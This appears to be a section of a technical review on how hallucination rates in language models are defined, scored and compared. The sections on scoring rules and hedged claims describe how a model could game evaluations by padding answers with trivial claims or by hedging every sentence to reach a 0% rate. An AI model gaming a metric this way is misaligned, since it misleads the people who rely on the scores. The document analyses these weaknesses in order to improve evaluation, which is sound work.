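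More complex descriptions tended to produce fewer errors, particularly departures from the description. The complexity score counts words and sentences, so this may mean that longer descriptions leave a model less to make up. Instructions that warned against the known types of error raised the diagrams' average F1 score by 4.0 percentage points across three other models, but the test included only 13 cases. The models still got relations wrong more often than any other part of the diagram.

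These results are better evidence of structural error than the Roget scores, because the model was given the source and did not have to rely on memory. Two competent designers can still draw different diagrams from one description, so an evaluator who compares a model's diagram with a single expert solution will count some legitimate choices as mistakes.

### Corrupted tables

The similar term "structured hallucination" refers to a different problem. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang studied a travel assistant that retrieves flights from a database and presents them to the user. The assistant sometimes changed times, abbreviated names or dropped rows without indicating an error. Hoang ran 50 queries under each of four conditions, for a total of 200 trials, and compared the output with saved copies of the database results.

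When a language model wrote out the results, it corrupted 11% to 13% of the table cells, with little average difference between the three output formats. On the longest lists, the formats failed in different ways, and one silently dropped rows. In the fourth condition, the software sent the database results straight to the user's screen alongside the model's text. The table was guaranteed to be correct because the model did not write it.

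"Structured" here describes the format of the data. A wrong departure time is an ordinary false claim with an ideal reference, and a missing row is an omission. An evaluator can find either without a measure of centrality. The study's practical lesson for relational data is that a system shouldn't use a language model to copy a table that software can display directly.

### Hallucination as a product of architecture

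Other authors call hallucination "structural" because they think the model's design causes it. This is a claim about why errors occur, whereas Boudourides's definition describes what an error looks like. The first version of his paper combined the two, arguing that the failures reflected the way language models predict text, with no mechanism for keeping to an external source. A test of a single model cannot establish that, because it includes no model with a different design for comparison.

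Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make the fullest case for the architectural view in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. They focus on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its central operation, attention, lets the model draw on every earlier token in the text when it computes the next one. They argue that attention relates words only to other words. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they say people also understand language through time, practical experience and what matters to them.

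Their main example is a prompt asking how Galileo's lessons about the motion of the planets influenced Aristotle. Aristotle died some nineteen centuries before Galileo was born, but a model may still write a fluent answer because the names and the subject often occur together. The same model may give both men's dates correctly when asked. On this view, the model has the dates, but nothing in its design prevents it from writing an answer that contradicts them.

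Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that rival explanations account for only some of the errors. They say gaps in the data can't explain why hallucinations persist after further training, and limits on text length can't explain errors in response to short, simple prompts. In their view, incentives are also secondary, because training that rewards complete answers only adds to a pressure to continue that the architecture already creates. If they are right, better incentives, such as tests that stop rewarding guesses, would reduce hallucination without removing its cause.

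The argument depends heavily on the claim that a transformer has no way to decline. This is true only in the sense that it must produce some token, and models can and do write "I don't know." This leaves the more modest point that nothing in the architecture guarantees they will write it at the right moments.

The account is also difficult to test. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that recent models are less likely to get the question about Aristotle wrong, but they attribute this to added safeguards that hide the underlying limit. If wrong answers support the theory and correct ones can always be attributed to safeguards, no result can count against it.

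### A test with Pythia and Mamba

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, June 2026) derived testable predictions from the architectural view and compared two families of models, Pythia and Mamba. Pythia uses attention, which draws directly on every earlier token. Mamba uses a state-space design, which processes the text in order and updates a running summary. Both families were trained on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way, so their models could be compared in five pairs of similar size, from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

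If attention causes hallucination, removing it should change the number of errors. Sadi and colleagues first put 200 difficult factual questions to the largest pair of models. Each model answered three correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182 questions. Replacing attention made no visible difference to the models' recall of obscure facts, but with scores this close to zero, the test could have missed a small effect.

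The second test used 111 better-known facts, 56 of them about capital cities. The researchers placed a false statement, such as one naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, among unrelated true statements and then asked the model about that fact. The table shows how often each model repeated the falsehood when the text was 31 lines long.

| Pair | Pythia | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million / 370 million | 94.6% | 50.8% |
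| 1 billion / 790 million | 97.3% | 70.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 96.4% | 29.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 95.5% | 76.3% |

The smallest pair is missing because those models often failed to read the planted line. The larger Mamba models could usually read it. The largest gave the right answer in seven of eight cases when the planted statement was true and the model had not already learned the fact. The difference between the designs remained when the researchers considered only facts that both models in a pair had already learned.

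Architecture clearly affects how these models handle a false statement in the text, but it is less clear that this is a difference in hallucination. The prompts included worked examples with the instruction to answer only from the text. A model that answers "Sydney" is therefore faithful to the text but factually wrong, while a Mamba model that answers "Canberra" is factually right but does not follow the instruction. Whether attention looks like the problem depends on whether the evaluator checks answers against the text or against real-world facts.

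Mamba's rate rose from 50.8% to 70.9%, fell to 29.4%, then rose to 76.3% as the models grew. These jumps suggest that something besides the basic design affects the rate, and Sadi and colleagues point out that the paired models also differ in their training settings and other components. They also note that earlier research found state-space models worse at copying from their input. Some of Mamba's apparent resistance to falsehoods may come from this weakness.

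A second experiment tested whether a model's early mistake causes later ones. The researchers took 111 wrong answers from three models trained as assistants, replaced the first false fact in each, and let the model continue. When the replacement was the correct fact, the share of answers that contained further errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But a different false fact worked about as well, so the improvement did not depend on the replacement being true. When asked for the fact on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases.

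In nearly every case the models lacked the fact to begin with, so it is hard to argue that their own earlier words led them to contradict something they had learned. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors leads to the same expectation for rare facts, and it applies to any model that assigns probabilities to text, whether or not it uses attention.

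## How verdicts become a hallucination rate

Once an evaluator has a verdict on every claim, they can calculate a hallucination rate by dividing, but they have to choose among several denominators. Suppose a model receives four questions in one conversation. Its first answer has 40 claims, two of them false. Its second has four, two of them false. Its third has six, all true, and it answers the fourth question with "I don't know."

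| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False claims among all claims | 4 of 50 | 8% |
| Average share of false claims per answer | (5% + 50% + 0%) / 3 | 18% |
| Questions that led to a false claim | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Answers with a false claim, leaving out the abstention | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Conversations with a false claim | 1 of 1 | 100% |

People call all of these figures hallucination rates, though they range from 8% to 100% for the same set of verdicts. The share of false claims matters most to someone who wants one fact from an answer, but a lawyer who plans to file the whole text should look at the share of answers with any error, because one invented case is enough to cause trouble.

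A chart in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives both kinds of rate for four of the company's earlier models.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

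o3 did very slightly better than GPT-4o when measured by claims and slightly worse when measured by answers. These gaps are small and the chart has no error margins, so both may be due to chance. The unit also changes the size of an improvement. The rate fell from o3 to gpt-5-thinking by 65% when measured by claims and by 78% when measured by answers. The answer rate counts only major errors, so it also depends on a judgement about severity.

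### Length and the spread of errors

A long answer has more chances to go wrong. If a share h of a model's claims is false and the errors are independent, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

| Claims in the answer | 1% of claims false | 5% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 40 | 33% | 87% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

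Independence between errors is a strong assumption. With 40 claims per answer and 5% of claims false, the share of answers containing an error could be as low as 5%, if one answer in twenty were false throughout, or as high as 100%, if every answer had exactly two errors. A more realistic case is a model that gets 1% of claims wrong on famous subjects and 9% wrong on obscure ones. If half its answers are about each, and errors are independent within each group, 5% of claims are still false overall, but about 65% of answers contain an error, rather than the 87% expected if every claim had the same 5% chance of being false.

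Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths from 100 to 500 words. Software split each biography into claims and checked them against a Wikipedia page, then searched Google for any claim the page did not support. The claim after a false one was slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1), and claims further apart showed no clear link. But the calculation compares each claim with the average for its own biography, so it can't show whether some biographies were much worse than others. The formula should therefore work reasonably well for a single answer if we know that answer's own error rate, but it works badly with a rate averaged over easy and hard subjects.

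Longer biographies also had a higher share of false claims, 9.5% at about 500 words compared with 5.5% at 100. If a long biography repeats the claims in a short one and adds others, with the same number of claims per word, the extra 400 words had an error rate of about 10.5%, nearly twice that of the first 100. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as Hendra virus, the rise was smaller, from 1.9% to 3.1%.

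One possible cause is that early errors lead to later ones. To test this, the researchers falsified the opening sentence, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let the model continue. The rest of the biography was no less accurate than before (91.2% of claims were right, compared with 90.8%). They concluded that the model mostly runs out of facts it has learned well, since accuracy fell further when it kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. This doesn't fit well with Fan and colleagues' suggestion that models build on their own mistakes, although Fan and colleagues' evidence came from follow-up questions rather than single answers.

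### Saying less

If later facts are less reliable, a model can lower its hallucination rate by leaving them out. Suppose it could write 40 claims about a subject. Twenty have a 1% chance of error each, another 15 have a 5% chance each, and the last five have a 21% chance each. The table assumes independent errors.

| What the model writes | Claims that are false | Answers with an error | True claims per answer |
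|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 claims | 5.0% | 88% | 38 |
| The best 35 | 2.7% | 62% | 34 |
| The best 20 | 1.0% | 18% | 20 |

Dropping the five weakest claims probably helps the reader, because it removes about half the errors and only a tenth of the true claims. Dropping twenty is harder to judge, because the claim rate falls by four-fifths but the reader loses nearly half of the true claims. Neither hallucination rate reflects that loss. Bang and colleagues' target of 32 supported claims does, and the expert points in Hebbar and colleagues' chess study are a better measure of it because they identify what the reader needed to know.

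In OpenAI's chart, the average answer from gpt-5-main had 5.9 correct claims, compared with 6.8 for GPT-4o. The published rates imply that false claims fell from about 1.0 to 0.6 per answer. Cutting claims at random would have left the share of claims that were false unchanged, so the newer model must have had more knowledge or been better at leaving out false claims.

### Abstention and the denominator

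Declining to answer is the extreme case of saying less. The table shows two invented models that each receive 100 short questions.

| | Cautious model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 12 | 65 |
| Wrong | 8 | 35 |
| "I don't know" | 80 | 0 |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 8% | 35% |
| Wrong, out of questions answered | 40% | 35% |

The cautious model hallucinates less than a quarter as often as the other model if the rate covers every question, but more often if the rate covers only answered questions. Counting only answered questions also has the drawback of comparing the models on different sets of questions. Kalai and colleagues report that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and o4-mini on 1%. A rate based on answered questions would compare gpt-5-thinking-mini on the half or so of the test it chose to answer with o4-mini on nearly all of it.

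A similar problem affects an older comparison. Techzine reported a hallucination rate of 33% for o3, about twice the 16% for its predecessor o1, and noted OpenAI's observation that o3 made more assertions, both right and wrong. If the rate covered all questions, a model that declined less often would score worse even if its answers were just as reliable. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers avoids the problem, since readers can then work out whichever rate they need.

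### The lower bound and the two sets behind it

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads models to guess wrongly and that most tests then reward guessing. Their result about pretraining is the bound from the start of this reference:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

V and E are the sets of valid and erroneous statements. The sorter's threshold is a probability of 1/|E|, and half of its test items are random errors. It can make two kinds of mistake:

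- **Accepting a false statement.** Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The sorter accepts it only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate in sorting.
- **Rejecting a valid statement.** The model writes each rejected statement with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of its output. Suppose they make up a fifth of the training text. A calibrated model then has about a fifth of its output below the threshold too, and nearly all of that has to be false.

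The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. In the birthday example, rejecting a fifth of the valid statements means a sorting error of 10%, since valid statements are half of the test. |V|/|E| is about 1/364, or 0.3%. For a perfectly calibrated model, δ is zero, so at least 19.7% of its output must be wrong (twice the sorting error, minus 0.3%).

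The bound assumes that every plausible output belongs to either V or E. The inequality holds for any division that counts everything in the training text as valid, but the resulting number depends on the division. The theory explains why errors occur, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the claim that Dr Osei directed the clinic for twelve years is an error. Choices like that produced rates from 20% to 80% for the Aldmoor answer.

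For open-ended prompts, such as a request for a biography, Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods. They add that considering degrees of hallucination would be natural, but the bound does not account for them. An answer with 40 claims and one wrong date falls into E, as does an answer that is wrong throughout. For long text, the bound therefore applies to the share of answers with at least one error, which approaches 100% as answers grow longer.

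### Why accuracy rewards guessing, and a penalty that does not

Training after pretraining could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Under this scoring, the confident model in the example gets 65 points and the other gets 12.

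"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examines ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (fixing software). Nine give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, and an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect to score

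p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which does not match their formula. With that penalty, the expected score would be positive for any answer with more than a 67% chance of being right.

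The two invented models would score as follows if they gave the same answers at every threshold.

| Threshold | Penalty | Cautious model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −12 | −40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −60 | −250 |

At a threshold of 0.75, both models do worse than one that declines every question. A model told the penalty could have withheld its weaker answers, which is the main reason to state it. Kalai and colleagues argue that if the threshold is hidden, no single model can be best at all thresholds unless it is always right. Stating the threshold in the prompt also lets an evaluator check whether a model answers less often as the penalty rises.

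The choice of threshold is still partly arbitrary. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error causes, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem and the user. People don't normally state a penalty when they ask a chatbot about a medicine, so a model's behaviour with a stated threshold is only indirect evidence of how it will behave without one.

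### Can the rule handle a paragraph?

The penalty rule is simple for a question with one answer, but it is very harsh if an evaluator scores a whole paragraph as right or wrong. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a paragraph of five claims has a 77% chance of being entirely right, and one of six claims has a 74% chance. At t = 0.75, the model should therefore stop after five claims. Even if each claim has a 99% chance of being right, it should stop after 28.

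Scoring claims separately is less wasteful. Each true claim earns 1 and each false claim loses t/(1 − t), so an answer with n claims, of which a share h is false, scores

n × (1 − h/(1 − t))

At t = 0.75, an answer with 40 claims and two errors scores 40 × (1 − 0.05/0.25), or 32. The rule also gives a model a reason to include or omit a claim, which a hallucination rate does not. In the earlier example with 40 possible claims, the model should include all of them at t = 0.75, because even the five weakest are 79% likely to be right. At t = 0.9, it should omit those five.

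But a model could now earn points by padding its answer. "Leeds is a city" counts as much as the date the clinic opened, and software that splits "opened in Leeds in 1998" into two claims doubles the points for that statement. Leaving out something vital, such as a hurricane from a weather forecast, lowers the score no more than leaving out a trivial detail. An evaluator could score only the claims on a list of what a good answer should contain, but an expert would have to write a list for every question.

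Unverifiable claims cause larger swings. With strict entailment and t = 0.75, the Aldmoor answer scores −11 if its four unverifiable claims count as wrong, and 1 if they count as abstentions. Judge error also raises the confidence a model needs before including a claim. With the judge described earlier, which catches 90% of hallucinations and clears 85% of sound claims, the model would need to be about 87% sure rather than 75%.

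The rule can therefore score mixed claims, but only after the evaluator has decided how to split the text, how to treat unverifiable claims and how much each point is worth. Kalai and colleagues call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" incomplete.

### Errors that survive rephrasing

Whether a model answers a question correctly can depend on how the question is phrased. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses this to divide errors into two types. An error is a semantic illusion if some equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does. The term "semantic illusion" comes from an old experiment in which people were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark and answered "two", even though they knew it was Noah's ark.

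Kim and colleagues define hallucination as a confident wrong answer. If no version of a question produces the right answer but the model says it is unsure in response to at least one, they label the case as expressed uncertainty instead.

The two models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, are fairly small and answered short factual questions without web access. The table shows how their wrong answers divided when each question had about ten versions.

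| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| One version also invites "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

A single invitation to admit ignorance removed most of the confabulations but hardly affected the semantic illusions. The share of errors that counted as hallucinations fell from 98% to 68%.

The types also responded differently to correction. Seven methods that use a model's uncertainty to find hallucinations led to the correction of, on average, about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and 2% to 4% of the confabulations they detected. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. The seven methods also missed half of the few confabulations that remained after the invitation.

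The same methods gave their highest hallucination scores to cases of expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues conclude that a detector can look good merely by flagging answers in which the model has already expressed doubt. This worry is reasonable, but their labels make it hard to assess, because each label describes a model's answers to many versions of a question, while the detectors received only the original. Under the published definition, a model can answer the original question with a confident falsehood and still be in the "expressed uncertainty" group because it said "I don't know" to another version. A detector would be right to flag that answer. If a model says "I don't know" to the original question but answers a paraphrase correctly, the definition counts this as a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination, even though the original reply contained no false claim.

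Lucky guesses may also cause confabulations to be counted as semantic illusions. A model that guesses with a 5% chance of success each time will be right at least once in 30 independent attempts about 79% of the time. The typical semantic illusion in the study was answered correctly under only 13% to 17% of the paraphrases, which is weak evidence that the model knows the answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that extra paraphrases can only move errors out of the confabulation group, and they treat its size as an upper limit.

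The distinction is still useful for deciding what to do about an error. If rewording helps, a developer can try simple changes to the prompt before adding a search system. To apply the test to a long answer, an evaluator would have to ask about each false claim separately, in about ten wordings.

### Scoring hedged claims

Kim and colleagues count both "I don't know" and answers that begin "I am not sure but maybe" as expressed uncertainty. Only the second kind contains a claim to check. Of the 24 researchers they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination and uncertainty should be kept separate, but only four said their work had done so.

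Suppose an answer contains seven plain claims, one of them false, and three claims with "probably", one of them false.

| Treatment of hedged claims | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Judge them as if they were plain | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Leave them out | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Include them but never count them as hallucinations | 1 of 10 (10%) |

Mickus and colleagues' guide is close to the first treatment. The last treatment is the easiest to exploit, because a model could reach a hallucination rate of 0% by adding "probably" to every sentence.

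A fairer test is whether the hedge suits the evidence, as "probably" does for Dr Osei's twelve years. When there is no source text, an evaluator can collect many claims with the same hedge and count how many are true. If readers take "probably" to mean about 70%, roughly 70 in 100 claims with that hedge should be true. If only 40 in 100 are true, the model is overconfident despite its hedges, and if 95 are true, it is underconfident.

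If the model gives a number, the evaluator can use the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts:

(q − o)²

Here q is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If the claim's real chance of being true is p, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. A model therefore gets its best expected score by giving its real confidence. A model that always gives 50% scores 0.25, while one that gives 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.16.

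Kalai and colleagues also favour partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty. But in ordinary prose models seldom state their confidence as a number, and an evaluator who translates "probably" into 70% makes another choice that affects the result. Claims hedged too vaguely to falsify should not count as supported.

For most evaluations of open-domain text, it is practical to keep each hedge attached to its claim and publish separate rates for plain and hedged claims, and the share of claims that are hedged. In the example, those figures are 1 in 7, 1 in 3 and 30%. If a later version of the model added "probably" to its false plain claim, the first figure would fall to zero, but the second would rise to 2 in 4 and the third to 40%.

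<!-- Note for the editor: this section leaves out the open-rubric case study from the 2026 Nature article. The research tool refused Nature's page as "not to be used" and said not to look for it elsewhere, and the researcher left it to you whether the copy already read may be used. If you clear it, the results belong after the penalty table. -->
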